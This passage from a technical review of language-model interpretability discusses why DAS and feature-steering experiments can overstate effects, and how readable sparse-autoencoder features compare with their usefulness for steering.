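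The usual DAS objective favours such directions because it rewards larger effects. At the last state before the output, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the whole state's effect, the DAS effect was typically within 3% of the whole state's.

Copying a trained direction from one input to another can change a model's output more than copying the whole state, and much of this excess comes from attention. In one example, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and patched in activity from a review of the opposite sentiment. Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the model's verdict 9% of the way to that of the other review, while copying only the trained direction moved it 86%. When attention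 patterns were frozen, the direction also moved it only 9%, so most of its effect had come from changing where later heads attended. Across all the places studied, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state as well as that of any trained direction, and repeating the test with attention frozen. These checks show how much of the effect the method may have added, but not whether the direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), while the misleading direction in their toy network had exactly the same effect as the whole state.

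### Steering towards a word

Steering can give a misleading result even without a trained direction. Suppose a feature detects the word "wait", and turning it up makes the model write "wait". The model then continues from text that contains the word. In worked solutions, "wait" often comes before a correction, so the model may well go back and check its work. Steering would then change how the model reasons, even if the feature represents only the word.

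As a control, a researcher could insert "wait" at the same points without steering and see whether the model checks its work just as often. If it does, the experiment gives no reason to think the feature does more than produce the word. A second control is to steer the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait" or similar words. If the model still checks its work, the feature probably does more than produce the word.

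*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes cases in Llama 3.1 8B in which the effects of steering a feature match a word better than they match the feature's label. One feature, labelled "references to coffee", is also active on "coffin" and seems to detect the token "coff". Given the text "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally writes about a coffin. With the feature turned down, it still does, but it uses words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Turning down another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, removed the word "exposure" from a sentence about camera settings.

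Other features behaved as their labels suggested. A feature for mentions of coffee was active in English, German and Japanese text, and turning it up changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. But the strength of steering can matter even when the label seems right. At a setting of 1, a tennis feature changed the answer about a favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a setting of 2. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering in late layers often had little effect. They chose these examples by hand, so their results show that such failures occur but not how often.

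### Readable features can be poor levers

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found that sparse autoencoders with clearer feature descriptions were only somewhat more likely to be better for steering. They scored 90 autoencoders for three models on how well a language model could predict the features' activity from their descriptions, and on how well steering the features introduced the intended concept while keeping the text fluent and relevant to the request. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so of two autoencoders chosen at random, the one with clearer descriptions was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

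Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This more than doubled average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on a scale that runs to 2. The clarity of an autoencoder's descriptions did not predict how much its score improved (correlation −0.069), and they conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective features.

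The data don't fully support this conclusion. The second correlation uses the percentage improvement rather than the final score, and an autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve. Both correlations also compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether the clearer features within one autoencoder are better for steering. The two "green" features in a Claude model are more direct evidence of a gap, because they looked alike but only one changed the answer.

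An experiment posted on a forum suggests one possible cause. Its author fine-tuned a version of Gemma 4 on prompts that set personality traits by number, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some features tracked the number closely, with correlations of up to about 0.9, but steering them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality. Steering along a direction calculated from the contrast between anxious and calm text did change it. The 32 features that contributed most to this direction included 11 that distinguished anxious from calm text, but none that tracked the number. The author proposes that some features respond to the setting while others produce the behaviour.

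The evidence for this explanation is weak. In a later test of 90 responses, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with how neurotic the responses were (−0.015). If the number hardly affects behaviour, we would not expect features that read it to affect behaviour either. The overlap of 11 features also arises partly because the researcher found both the features and the direction by contrasting anxious with calm text. For refusal, the features that detected harmful prompts overlapped substantially with those that contributed to the steering direction (13 of the top 32), so detecting something and acting on it do not always depend on different features.
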